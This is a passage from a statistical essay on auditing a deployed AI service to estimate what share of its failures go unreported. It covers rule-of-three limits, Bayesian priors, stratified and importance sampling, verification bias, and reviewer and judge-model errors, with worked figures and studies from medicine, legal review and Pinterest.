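An audit of 100,000 interactions has a 37% chance of finding no missed failures even though the service misses 1,000 a month. An estimate of ν = 0 would therefore not be credible, and it is more useful to ask how large ν could be without making a count of zero surprising.

The chance that n interactions contain no missed failures is (1 − ν)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−nν) when ν is small. This equals 5% when nν = ln 20 ≈ 2.996. If ν were greater than 3/n, reviewers would have at least a 95% chance of finding at least one missed failure. This gives the rule of three, which is that after n interactions with no missed failures, ν is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons remember this rule whenever they read about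 an operation with a complication rate of zero.

For an audit of 100,000 interactions, the rule gives an upper limit of 3 missed failures per 100,000, or 3,000 a month. With 1,000 reports a month, the audit shows only that p is above 0.25.

The same rule gives the smallest audit that can show that p is at least some value p₀. Since ν = μ(1 − p)/p, the company has to show that ν is no more than μ(1 − p₀)/p₀. Setting 3/n equal to this limit gives

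n ≥ 3p₀ / [μ(1 − p₀)]

With μ = 1 in 100,000, the audit must cover 300,000 interactions for p₀ = 0.5, 2.7 million for p₀ = 0.9 and almost 30 million for p₀ = 0.99. If the company received 100 reports a month instead of 1,000, each of these figures would be ten times as large.

These minimum sizes are enough only if reviewers find no missed failures. A company that actually catches 99% of its failures would expect 0.27 missed failures in 2.7 million interactions, so it has about a 24% risk of finding at least one and being unable to show that p is above 0.9. It can reduce this risk by planning a larger audit that allows for one missed failure. With one missed failure, the 95% upper limit for ν is 4.74/n instead of 3/n, so the audit needs about 4.3 million interactions. The larger audit lowers the risk to 7%.

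Allowing for a missed failure also makes the result less sensitive to labelling mistakes. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, discuss a rule under which lawyers set aside ten relevant documents chosen at random and keep searching until they have found all ten. This gives 95% confidence that recall is at least 74%. They point out that a single labelling mistake could have large consequences because the search must find every document in the sample. A zero-miss audit has the same weakness, since it fails if a reviewer wrongly labels even one acceptable response a failure.

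The company must also not repeat the audit until it passes. Lewis and colleagues describe lawyers who check a random sample of the documents they haven't read, stop if none is relevant, and otherwise resume the search and check again later. The more often they check, the more likely they are to stop because of a lucky sample. Suppose the AI company catches exactly half of its failures and audits 300,000 interactions every month. Each audit has a 5% chance of finding no missed failures, so the chance that at least one of the year's 12 audits finds none is 46%. If conditions haven't changed, the company should pool the results of all its audits.

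### How a prior can make a small audit look decisive

When reviewers find no unreported failures, the result of a Bayesian analysis may depend largely on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.8% on the risk. Using a prior centred on the old agent's known risk of 0.15% lowers that limit to 0.11%.

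They prefer the smaller figure because it is silly to ignore what doctors know about a similar drug. But a company's opinion of its own reporting system isn't much like a long medical record, and that opinion is often what the audit is supposed to check.

For example, suppose the staff believe that they catch about 90% of failures and express this as a Beta(18, 2) prior for p, with a matching Gamma(20, 1,800,000) prior for λ. The prior for ν is then Gamma(2, 1,800,000), which is equivalent to having already audited 1.8 million interactions and found two missed failures. After 1,000 reports and no audit, the staff would put a 95% probability on p being above 0.79. If reviewers then read 100,000 interactions and find no missed failures, this limit rises only to 0.80. A summary that gave only the final limit would make the audit look like strong evidence, although on its own it supports only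 p > 0.25.

A prior that is meant to be neutral doesn't remove the problem. With no missed failures in 100,000 interactions, a nearly flat prior on ν, Gamma(1, 0), gives a 95% limit of p > 0.25, while another standard choice, Gamma(0.5, 0), gives p > 0.34. Winkler and colleagues found similar disagreement in their example, where supposedly noninformative priors gave upper limits on the risk ranging from 1.8% to almost zero. The company should therefore publish its estimates from before and after the audit together, and show the result under a weaker prior.

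Priors can also mislead a company when it plans the audit. Rahme, Joseph and Gyorkos (2000), in *Bayesian sample size determination for estimating binomial parameters*, calculated how many pregnant women a survey in Quebec would have to test for a parasite to get an interval 10 percentage points wide. If they treated the test's error rates as known exactly, 309 women were enough. But the rates came from an earlier trial with only 68 infected and 22 uninfected women, and allowing for uncertainty about them raised the number to about 580. With a slightly different prior based on the same trial, even 2,000 women were too few. Testing more women wouldn't help much because the results would add little information about the test's errors.

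### Dividing a budget between reports and reviews

If the cheap and the expensive measurements both cost money, the researcher must choose how many of each to buy. Ham and colleagues recount that Tenenbein's 1970 design set both sample sizes by weighing cost against precision. Stamey and colleagues solved the same problem for rare occurrences such as bird nests.

Let c₀ be the cost of searching one unit quickly and c₁ the cost of searching it thoroughly. The aim is to minimise the variance of the estimated rate,

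μ/(N + n) + ν/n

while keeping the total cost, c₀N + c₁n, within budget. At the best split, spending another dollar on either kind of search would lower the variance by the same amount. A little calculus then gives the share of the searched area that should receive the thorough search:

n/(N + n) = √[ (1 − p)/p × c₀/(c₁ − c₀) ]

This share rises when quick searches miss more or thorough searches become cheaper. Stamey and colleagues assume a budget of $750 and a cost per 1,000 feet of canal bank of $75 for a thorough search and $8 for a quick one. If the quick search finds 34% of nests, the share is 48%, and the best plan is to search about 8,970 feet thoroughly and 9,660 feet quickly. If it finds 85%, the share falls to 15%, and the best plan is to search about 6,140 feet thoroughly and 36,170 feet quickly.

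Using the formula requires a value of p before the main search, and they suggest getting one from a small pilot. A rough value may be enough. Their example uses 34%, although they had estimated 27% from the nest data. Using 27% would lengthen the thorough search by only about 3%, to 9,250 feet, but would shorten the quick search more, from 9,660 to 7,030 feet.

An AI company collects its reports anyway, so it only has to decide how large an audit to pay for. If reviewing an interaction costs $0.50 and one in 100,000 contains a missed failure, the company pays about $50,000 for each missed failure it finds. An audit that finds 25 costs about $1.25 million, and one that finds 100 costs about $5 million. Reviewing risky interactions at a higher rate can lower these costs.

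Some companies may only need to know whether the failure rate is above or below a limit, which can take fewer reviews than estimating the rate. Ham and colleagues propose a sequential test that compares two possible rates and stops once the evidence for one of them is strong enough. For each interaction, the test can use an AI judgment, a human judgment, or an AI judgment followed by a human check. In numerical experiments that varied the price of human review, it cost up to 36% less than the cheaper of human-only or AI-only review. The test covers only the total failure rate, so a company that also wants to estimate p still has to match failures to reports.

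### Stopping after a fixed number of missed failures

A company that fixes n in advance has to guess ν, and a bad guess may leave it with only two missed failures or with hundreds more than it needs. *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) points out that no fixed sample size can guarantee a given relative precision unless the rate is known to be above some minimum. The company can instead fix the number of missed failures, k, and have reviewers continue until they find that many. It doesn't need to know ν at the start, and reviewers will read k/ν interactions on average.

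The precision is now predictable, but the number of interactions needed varies. With k = 25 and p = 0.5, the audit takes 2.5 million interactions on average, and 95% of such audits would take between about 1.6 and 3.6 million.

The usual estimate, k/n, is slightly too high under this rule because the audit always ends on a missed failure. On average, it is about 11% too high with k = 10 and about 4% too high with k = 25. Dividing k − 1 by n − 1 removes the bias. According to *Estimation of a Probability with Guaranteed Normalized Mean Absolute Error* (Mendo, 2009), the unbiased estimate has a mean squared relative error below 1/(k − 2), whatever the true rate. To guarantee a typical error of no more than 20%, the company therefore needs 27 missed failures instead of 25.

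Huber's *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin* (2013) modifies the method so that the distribution of the relative error doesn't depend on the rate. For each interaction, the analyst draws a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1, instead of counting the interaction as 1, and adds these numbers up until the kth missed failure. The estimate is k − 1 divided by the total. Huber calculates that k must be 388 for the estimate to be within 10% of the truth with 95% confidence, which for the AI service means about 39 million interactions. At a rate of 1 in 100, the method needed only 2% or 3% more observations than the ideal fixed sample size, which an analyst could choose only by already knowing the rate.

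Confidence intervals also depend on the stopping rule. Suppose reviewers have read 1 million interactions and found ten missed failures. If the company had fixed n at 1 million, the exact 95% interval for ν would be 4.8 to 18.4 per million. If it had planned to stop at the tenth missed failure, the interval would be 4.8 to 17.1 per million. Bai and Lam give formulas for both designs. The Bayesian posterior for ν is still Gamma(β + m, r + n) under either design, because the probability of the data depends on ν in the same way.

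The company can't watch the estimate and stop the audit when it looks good, because the estimate would then be too high on average. Lewis and colleagues give a simple example in which lawyers stop searching as soon as the estimated recall reaches 50%. With a sample of ten relevant documents, the true recall when they stop averages about 45%. An AI company that ended its audit the first time the estimate of p rose above 0.9 would overstate p for the same reason.

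Reviewers must also work through the sample in random order. An interaction that contains a failure may take longer to assess than an ordinary one. If several people review at once, the reviews still unfinished when someone finds the 25th missed failure may therefore contain a disproportionate number of failures. The company should finish reviewing every interaction that came earlier in the random order before it decides where the 25th missed failure falls in that order.

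If almost nothing goes unreported, reviewers could read for a very long time, so the company needs to cap the number of interactions. It might plan to stop at 25 missed failures or 5 million interactions, whichever comes first. The analyst then uses the formulas for a fixed number of missed failures if reviewers reach 25 first, and the formulas for a fixed n if they reach the cap first. Both intervals keep their 95% guarantee as long as the company set the rule in advance. Reaching the cap with no missed failures would put ν below 6 in 10 million and p above 0.94.

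## Sampling flagged, unflagged and high-risk interactions at different rates

Estimates will be biased if someone treats all the interactions that staff reviewed as a random sample. Staff already review most of the interactions that a classifier has flagged or a user has complained about, and failures are common among these. A company that can't afford 2.5 million reviews will be tempted to look for failures there.

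Suppose the service has 20,000 flagged interactions in the month, and staff confirm that 1,000 of them are failures. Reviewers also read a random sample of 100,000 of the other 99.98 million interactions and find one failure. Staff reviewed every flagged interaction but only about one in 1,000 of the others, so the one unflagged failure represents about 1,000, and the company catches about half of its failures. Without this weighting, the company would seem to catch 99.9% of its failures (1,000 of 1,001), and its failure rate would seem to be 1 in 120 (1,001 of 120,000) instead of about 1 in 50,000.

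Medical researchers call this verification bias, because doctors mostly verify a diagnosis in patients whose first test was positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of a scan used to screen 500 people for cancer. Of the 100 people with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling up the biopsy results to the full size of each group gives about 67 of 117, or 57%.

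Ham and colleagues credit Begg and Greenes with showing in 1983 that an analysis has to allow for this kind of selective checking. The simplest correction assumes that only the test result affected who was checked. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) warns that age, sex and symptoms can matter as well. The same problem would arise at an AI company if reviewers picked unflagged interactions that looked odd to them. They would probably find more failures than in a random sample of the same size, so scaling up their count would overstate the number missed. A company avoids this by choosing interactions at random and recording each one's chance of selection.

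### Weighting the missed failures

The basic remedy is to review every flagged interaction and a random sample of the rest. Let R be the number of reported failures and U the number of unflagged interactions. If reviewers examine n of the unflagged interactions and find m failures, each of those has a sampling weight of U/n. The estimated number of missed failures is mU/n, so

p̂ = R / (R + mU/n)

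If R = 1,000, m = 1 and the weight is about 1,000, p̂ is about 0.5. Carefully reviewing the flagged interactions again may also uncover failures that triage staff wrongly dismissed. These count as missed failures too, but each has a weight of 1 because reviewers checked every flagged interaction.

Weighting removes the bias but can leave a very imprecise estimate. If the reviewers had found no unflagged failures, p̂ would have been 100%, and if they had found two, it would have been 33%. Cronin and Vickers show the same instability in their screening example, where the corrected figure of 57% would rise to 77% with two missed cancers instead of five, and to 87% with one. One published study that they reanalysed had reported that a self-administered swab test detected 100% of cervical disease after correction, but the study had found no missed cases, and a single one would have lowered the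 figure to 70%. The estimate of 65% from a study of heart scans with 32 missed cases was much more stable. Changing the number of missed cases to 25 or 40 moved it by only three percentage points.

Hospitals have this problem when they use software to search electronic health records for patients with a particular condition. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) proposes a full procedure for checking such software. Doctors review the charts of every patient the software identifies and of a random sample of the others. The formula above then gives an estimate of the share of cases the software detects.

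To get a confidence interval, Tang and colleagues first estimate the variance of the number of missed cases:

U² (1 − f) q(1 − q) / (n − 1)

Here q = m/n is the share of missed cases in the sample, and f = n/U is the share of unflagged patients whose charts the doctors review. The factor 1 − f shrinks the variance to zero as the sample approaches the whole group. They calculate the interval on the log-odds scale and convert it back to probabilities, which keeps both ends between 0 and 1. For rare failures, the standard error of the log-odds simplifies to about √((1 − f)/m). With ten missed failures and a small f, this is 0.32, which matches the earlier formula. Their version has no term for chance variation in R because it treats R as a known count.

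If the sample contains no missed cases, they use an exact upper limit instead. This limit is a little more cautious than the rule of three because it leaves a 2.5% chance of error on the upper side instead of 5%.

Their method for choosing the sample size adds up the software's predicted probabilities for the unflagged patients to get an expected number of missed cases. The planner then calculates how wide the interval would be for several sample sizes and picks the smallest one that is precise enough. An AI company using this method could choose too small a sample if its classifier scores harmless interactions too high. If their average score is 0.0001, the scores of 100 million interactions add up to 10,000 expected misses, ten times the true number in the example. The company would then plan an audit of 250,000 interactions, which would find two or three missed failures instead of the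 expected 25.

Tang and colleagues tested the method in 162 simulated scenarios with 2,000 runs each. Treating the reviewed patients as a random sample overstated the detection probability by 13 percentage points on average, while the weighted estimate was too high by about half a point. The 95% intervals for the detection probability contained the true value 96% of the time. The results got worse when the researchers made the odds of review 20% higher for patients who really had the disease, a slight departure from random sampling.

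For the AI service, this design takes about as much work as a simple random audit, because removing 20,000 flagged interactions from 100 million still leaves nearly 100 million to sample from. The company can save much work only by sorting the unflagged interactions by risk.

### Reviewing risky interactions more often

A risk score is a cheap model's guess that an interaction contains a failure. The company uses it only to decide what to review, and reviewers still decide what counts as a failure. Suppose the company uses the scores to divide its unflagged traffic into groups, a method called stratified sampling. Group h contains a share W_h of the interactions and has a missed rate ν_h. If reviewers examine n_h interactions in it at random and find m_h missed failures, the overall estimate is

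ν̂ = Σ W_h m_h / n_h

and for rare failures its variance is about Σ W_h² ν_h / n_h. One more review in group h lowers the variance by about W_h² ν_h / n_h². Under the best plan, an extra review is worth the same in every group, which means that

n_h is proportional to W_h √ν_h

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, who also worked out double sampling. A group with 100 times the missed rate of another is reviewed only 10 times as often, because a lower missed rate in a huge group can still add up to many failures. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that a planner can reach the best whole-number allocation by giving each new review to the group where it lowers the variance most. If reviews cost more in some groups, the planner divides each group's W_h √ν_h by the square root of its cost per review.

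In the running example, the service misses 1,000 failures a month, and a simple audit needs 2.5 million reviews to estimate ν with a standard error of 20%. Suppose the riskiest 0.1% of traffic, or 100,000 interactions, contains 80% of the missed failures. The rate of missed failures is then 1 in 125 in this group and about 1 in 500,000 in the other 99.9 million interactions. The square roots of these rates differ by a factor of 63, so reviewers should sample high-risk interactions at 63 times the rate of the others. The company then reaches the same 20% standard error with about 560,000 reviews, including 34,000 in the high-risk group. At $0.50 a review, the cost falls from $1.25 million to about $280,000.

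If the high-risk group contained 99% of the missed failures, about 43,000 reviews would be enough, and they would cost about $22,000. The company would also have to pay $10,000 to score the month's traffic, at a hundredth of a cent per interaction.

The earlier target of 25 missed failures still applies, but it now refers to the effective number, because the failures have different weights. The effective number is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the audit of 560,000, reviewers expect to find about 270 missed failures in the high-risk group, each with a weight of 3, and about one in the low-risk group, with a weight of 188. The effective number is therefore about 25.

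The improvement depends on reviewing the groups at different rates. If the company divided its reviews in proportion to traffic, only 0.1% of them would come from the high-risk group, and the number of reviews needed would fall by less than 1%.

### The limit on the saving

Write s for the share of missed failures in the high-risk group and W for that group's share of traffic. Substituting Neyman allocation into the variance gives

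reviews needed = (simple audit size) × [√(Ws) + √((1 − W)(1 − s))]²

In the best case, the high-risk group would be so small that reviewing it took no effort. The first square root would then be 0 and 1 − W would be 1, so the company would still need (1 − s) times as many reviews as a simple audit. If the high-risk group contains more than its proportional share of missed failures, the saving therefore can't exceed a factor of 1/(1 − s), where 1 − s is the share of missed failures outside that group.

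The table shows the number of reviews needed for a standard error of 20% when the high-risk group is 0.1% of traffic.

| Share of missed failures in the high-risk group | Reviews needed | Saving compared with a simple audit | Largest possible saving | Missed failures expected in low-risk reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 20 |
| 50% | 1.3 million | 1.9 times | 2 times | 6 |
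| 80% | 560,000 | 4.4 times | 5 times | 1 |
| 99% | 43,000 | 58 times | 100 times | 0.003 |

Even a risk score that found four-fifths of the missed failures in a thousandth of the traffic would reduce the review work by at most a factor of five. Most of the reviews would still go to the low-risk group, so making the high-risk group easier to search would barely help.

The last column shows that the larger savings make reviewers more likely to find no missed failures in the low-risk group. With 560,000 reviews, the chance is 35%. The estimate would then be about 800 missed failures with an apparent standard error of 49, which looks precise but leaves out the 200 in the low-risk group. If this happens, the company should report an upper limit for that group instead of zero, which is 560 missed failures by the rule of three.

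The plan for 43,000 reviews is worse. Its standard error is 20% only when averaged over many audits. About 997 audits in 1,000 would find no failures in the low-risk group, and the other three would find one that counts as about 3,000 in the estimate. A typical audit would estimate 990 missed failures, but its 33,000 low-risk reviews could not rule out another 9,100 in the low-risk group. To show that this group contains no more than 200 missed failures, reviewers would have to read about 1.5 million low-risk interactions without finding any.

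So 43,000 reviews are enough only if the company already has good evidence that 99% of its missed failures are in the high-risk group. It could gather that evidence over time. Twelve monthly audits of this size would include about 394,000 low-risk interactions. If reviewers found no failures among them, the company could rule out more than about 760 failures a month in the low-risk group, as long as the rate had stayed the same all year.

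### Scores that share the flags' blind spots

Testing a risk score on failures the company already knows about can overstate how well it finds unreported ones, because the known failures are those that flags or users caught. If the score comes from the same classifier as the flags, or a similar one, it will rank the flagged failures highly for the same reasons they were flagged, and it may give low scores to the failures that the flags missed.

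Suppose the riskiest 0.1% of traffic contains 99% of the reported failures but only 10% of the missed ones. The company assumes that both are distributed the same way and plans 43,000 reviews. Reviewers find about ten missed failures in the high-risk group, which represent 100 for the month. They read only 33,000 interactions in the low-risk group, so there is a 74% chance that they find no missed failures there. In that case, the company would estimate that it missed 100 failures when it missed 1,000, and that p is 0.91 when it is 0.5. The estimate of missed failures is still unbiased, because the other 26% of audits greatly overestimate the number, but most companies in this position would conclude that their reporting works well.

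A company whose classifier misses many failures has the most to learn from an audit. But if its risk score misses the same failures, sampling high-risk interactions at a higher rate will barely reduce the number of reviews needed. In the table's first row, where the score puts 10% of missed failures in the high-risk group, the audit needs 2.3 million reviews.

Using another company's model may not help much, since different models often make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three leading language models from different providers as judges. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Judges from different providers were about as strongly correlated as judges from the same one. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more correlation between models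 from the same developer, and between more accurate models. Using a different kind of model may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper type of judge.

These studies compared judges on labelling tasks, so they don't show how often a risk score and a flag miss the same deployment failure, but they are a good reason not to assume that the two miss failures independently. The company could look for signals that don't depend on a model reading the output, such as users rephrasing a request several times or undoing an agent's work. Whichever score it uses, the company can only estimate how many unflagged failures the score overlooks by auditing a sample of low-risk traffic.

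### Learning the missed rates from a pilot

Neyman allocation requires the missed rate in each group, which is unknown before the audit, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. One solution is to review a random pilot sample, estimate the rates and use them to allocate the remaining reviews. According to *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators With Multiple Parameters*, previous work has found that spreading the reviews over two to six waves in this way is useful when the data available before review are not enough to guide the allocation.

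If a small pilot finds no failures in a group, a simple calculation sets that group's missed rate at zero and assigns it hardly any further reviews. In simulations by Morikawa and colleagues, methods that treated sparse pilot estimates as exact could have more than ten times the error of the ideal allocation. Their own method tracks the uncertainty about each group. Before every review, it draws a plausible variance for each group at random and picks the group where a review would help most if those variances were right. Groups with few reviews have very uncertain variances, so the method still picks them from time to time. On a set of online comments, its mean squared error was within about 8% of the ideal and roughly 7–14% lower than that of an equal split.

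Tang and colleagues use a more cautious method with one pilot and one further wave. Before looking at any results, they divide the unflagged patients into five groups by risk score. After the pilot, they estimate the missed rate in each group as (failures found + ½)/(patients reviewed + 1), which is never zero. They switch to Neyman allocation for the further wave if continued random sampling would give more than 1.1 times the variance, and otherwise they keep sampling at random.

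The final estimate is a weighted average of two others. The first uses only the pilot. The second adds the failures found in the pilot to the weighted failures from the second wave. Using the second estimate alone would be risky, because a group with no failures in its second wave would appear to have no uncertainty. The weight given to each estimate depends only on sample sizes, so chance results can't affect it.

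In the simulations, the adaptive wave reduced error by about 4% when missed cases were strongly concentrated in the high-risk groups. It did best when the disease was also more common. When the risk score did not help locate the missed cases, the method sometimes switched anyway, but this did little harm.

The researchers also tested the method on software that looks for breast cancer recurrences. They had reviewed the charts of all 3,336 eligible patients at Duke University's health system, so they knew the right answers and could simulate smaller audits. They looked for recurrences within three, four and five years among patients with long enough records. For each period they drew 500 samples of unflagged patients, starting with a pilot of 75.

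| Recurrence within | Unflagged charts reviewed | Missed cases expected in them | True detection probability | Middle 95% of estimates, random sample | Typical error, random sample | Typical error, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 125 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.45 to 0.87 | 0.136 | 0.137 |
| 4 years | 150 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.49 to 0.94 | 0.111 | 0.108 |
| 5 years | 175 | 6 | 0.68 | 0.56 to 0.85 | 0.080 | 0.082 |

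The adaptive method did slightly better for the four-year period and slightly worse for the other two. It switched to Neyman allocation in 12%, 23% and 46% of the samples. Part of the explanation is that even with perfect knowledge of the missed rates, Neyman allocation would have reduced the variance by only 7% for three years and 19% for five. The pilots also contained only one to three missed cases on average, spread over five groups, so they gave little information about where the others were.

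*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) got similarly small improvements when it used automatic scores to allocate human labels. In one set of human preferences, mean squared error fell by 3% with one model's scores and by 7% with another's, and the method could help or harm depending on the data and the judge. An AI service has more to gain than these studies did if its missed failures are highly concentrated, but a random pilot would need to be large to show this. In the example where the high-risk group contains 80% of missed failures, a random pilot of 100,000 interactions would find only one missed failure on average. The company would do better to review a fixed number of interactions from each group, because 1,000 reviews of high-risk interactions would find about eight missed failures.

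### A separate probability for each interaction

A company can also use importance sampling, which gives each interaction its own chance of selection based on its risk score, instead of sorting interactions into groups. Each missed failure that reviewers find counts as one divided by its probability of selection, so a failure with a 1 in 200 chance of being selected counts as 200 failures. If the risk score were the probability of a missed failure, the best plan would make the chance of selection proportional to the square root of the score, as in Neyman allocation.

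Every interaction must have some chance of being selected. If the company reviewed only the riskiest 0.1% of traffic, its estimate would approach 800 missed failures instead of 1,000, and reviewing more of that traffic would not reveal the other 200. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Risk-matched case-control sampling and semiparametric weight calibration for efficient biomarker assessment*, point out that a common medical design breaks this rule. Researchers match each patient with a similar healthy person, so healthy people who resemble no patient can never enter the sample. An AI company could do the same by accident if some of its traffic has no risk score, for example because it comes through an interface that the classifier doesn't monitor. The company should sample that traffic as a separate group.

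A very small chance of selection causes a different problem. If reviewers find a failure that had a 1 in 10 million chance of being selected, it adds 10 million missed failures to the estimate. Zhang and colleagues avoid such small chances by giving everyone in a broad risk group the same chance of selection.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026), by two Amazon researchers, describes a way to estimate the error rates of deployed classifiers from a single batch of labels. The researchers divided the cases into groups and gave each group a share of the labels equal to its share of the cases. Within each group, they chose cases to label with probabilities that depended on a score, such as the classifier's uncertainty. They didn't use Neyman allocation because they had no labels from which to estimate each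 group's variance.

On a proprietary dataset of 342,035 cases, with 500 labels, random sampling had 6.3 times the mean squared error of the combined method, 4.2 times that of importance sampling alone and 2.6 times that of grouping alone. The combined method also protected against a poor score. On a small set of breast cancer cases, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but random sampling had 1.65 times the error of the combined method.

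The combined method was sometimes less accurate than importance sampling alone. On a set of handwritten digits with 80 labels, random sampling had 3.4 times the error of importance sampling but only 2.2 times the error of the combined method. Importance sampling was also more accurate on the proprietary data with 2,500 labels, although the difference was well within the uncertainty of the simulations. Grouping prevents a sample from containing too many cases of one kind by chance, but when each group's share of the labels is fixed, the sampler can't move labels into the groups with the most errors. A method that updated its probabilities as labels came in did better still on a larger set of digits.

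The lowest error rate in these tests was 0.44%, on the proprietary data, which is 440 times the missed rate of 1 in 100,000 in the running example. A random sample of 2,500 cases would contain on average 11 errors at the higher rate, but only 0.025 missed failures at the lower one. The formulas still apply at such low rates, but these experiments don't show whether a score could pick out failures that rare.

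Pinterest has used importance sampling every day for more than a year to estimate what share of views go to images and videos that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. It draws items with probabilities proportional to

Cᵃ (sᵇ + e)

where C is the number of views an item got that day, s is its risk score and e is a small positive number. The exponents a and b control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and Pinterest normally sets both to 1. The number e prevents any item's chance from falling to zero, and items without a score get a substitute such as the day's median. A language model then labels the sampled items, and people check some of its labels. For three of Pinterest's policies, using the risk score raised the share of violations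 in the sample by factors of 6, 11 and 11 compared with sampling by views alone.

Sampling risky items even more heavily can make the estimate less precise. The team simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, and drew samples of 10,000. Raising b from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about a further 15%. But at b = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at b = 1, even though a fifth of the sampled items were violations. A few sampled items had such small chances of selection that their large weights dominated the estimate. To detect this problem, Pinterest calculates an effective sample size by applying the formula for the effective number of missed failures to all the sampled items. At b = 4, the 10,000 items were equivalent to only about 100 equally weighted ones.

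The effective sample size does not always fall when the score gets worse. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores much less informative, the confidence interval widened by 63% but the effective sample size hardly changed. The estimates remained unbiased, and the extra uncertainty came from finding fewer violations. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violations found. An AI company could calculate the effective number of missed failures directly, but the result would still be of little use if reviewers found none in the low-risk traffic.

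Across Pinterest's policies, the measured share of violating views correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. If users always reported the same proportion of violations, the two would rise and fall together apart from random variation. The weak correlation suggests that the detection probability varies a lot, perhaps because some users don't report rule-breaking content that they were looking for. The evidence is limited, because Dobi and colleagues don't say how weak the correlation is, and noise in either measure would also reduce it. They also don't describe matching the sampled violations to user reports, so the system measures something like λ but not p. If Pinterest checked whether each violation in its daily sample had already been reported, it could estimate p as well without labelling any more items.

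## When the reviewers also make mistakes

The estimates so far assume that reviewers label every interaction correctly. In practice, both people and judge models (language models that label interactions as failures or not) sometimes call an acceptable interaction a failure or overlook a real one. The false positive rate, F, is the share of acceptable interactions that a reviewer wrongly calls failures. Sensitivity, S, is the share of real failures that a reviewer recognises. False positives make the company's reporting look worse than it is, but they take fairly little effort to remove. Overlooked failures usually make the reporting look better than it is, and the company may never learn of them.

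### False positives

The audit of 1 million interactions contains 20 real failures, 10 with reports and 10 without. Suppose reviewers recognise all 20 but also label 1 in 10,000 acceptable interactions as failures. Even this low error rate adds about 100 false failures. Hardly any of these will have a confirmed report, so they look like missed failures, and m rises from 10 to about 110. The company would estimate 12,000 failures a month instead of 2,000, and p̂ would fall from 0.5 to about 0.08.

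Dobi and colleagues, at Pinterest, work out the general rule. When failures are rare, the relative error in the measured failure rate is about

F/λ − (1 − S)

Missed failures can lower the measured rate by at most 100%, but false positives can raise it by more than that. In the example, F/λ is 5, so the measured rate is six times the true one.

The remedy is to have an expert check everything the reviewers call a failure. Checking the 120 interactions here at $50 each costs $6,000, compared with $500,000 for the audit itself at $0.50 an interaction. If the experts wrongly confirm 2% of the false positives, two remain and p̂ is 0.45. The share could well be higher than 2%, because the cases reviewers get wrong are often close calls. Dobi and colleagues found that their labeller's false positives were typically borderline material and rarely harmless content. The checks also become expensive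 if F is high. A judge model that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable interactions would produce 10,000 false positives in this audit, and the company would probably check only a random sample of them.

### Failures that reports and reviewers both miss

Experts who check only the cases that reviewers flagged as failures can't find the failures that reviewers missed. Random misses would matter less, but the failures that users and classifiers don't notice are likely to be hard for reviewers to notice too.

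Suppose half of all failures are easy to spot. The company's routine channels report 70% of these, and reviewers recognise 95%. The other half are hard, with a 10% chance of a report and a 30% chance of recognition. The true detection probability is the average of 70% and 10%, or 0.40. The reviewers find only 62.5% of the failures in their sample, and most of those are easy ones. Of the failures they find, about 56% already have reports:

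(0.5 × 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.3475/0.625 = 0.556

In general, the share of found failures that have reports is

p + Cov(chance of a report, chance of recognition) / S

where the covariance is taken across all failures and S is the average sensitivity. The share equals p only if the failures that the company tends to catch are no easier for reviewers to recognise than the others.

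The estimator that combines the audit with the month's reports does slightly worse here. With 1,000 reports and p = 0.40, the service has 2,500 failures a month, of which 1,500 are missed. Reviewers recognise only 46% of the missed failures, so the company would estimate about 690 missed failures, 1,690 failures in total and a p of 0.59. This estimator can be wrong even when reviewers recognise every kind of failure equally well. At a uniform sensitivity of 62.5%, the share of found failures with reports would be correct, at 0.40, but the combined estimate would be 0.52, because it includes all the reports and only 62.5% of the missed failures.

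The company might try to measure sensitivity by checking how many of the sample's reported failures the reviewers recognised. In this example they would recognise 87% of them, which is a poor guide to the sensitivity that matters, 46%. The sample also contains only ten reported failures, and finding eight or nine of them wouldn't alert the company to a problem.

A direct measurement requires a second, better review of interactions that the first reviewers passed. In this example, the audit of 1 million interactions contains 25 failures, and reviewers overlook about nine. These nine are about as rare among the passed interactions as the original failures were in the whole audit. Even perfect second reviewers who read 100,000 of the passed interactions would have a 39% chance of finding no failures. To find 25 overlooked failures, they would have to read about 2.7 million interactions, more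 than the whole first audit. They would also need a way to detect what the first reviewers could not, such as running the code that a model wrote or looking up the sources it cited.

### Two corrections for judge models

A judge model can label all 100 million interactions, and if the company knows how often the judge is wrong, it can correct the result. Let g be the share of all interactions that the judge calls failures. Some of these are real and some are false positives:

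g = Sλ + F(1 − λ)

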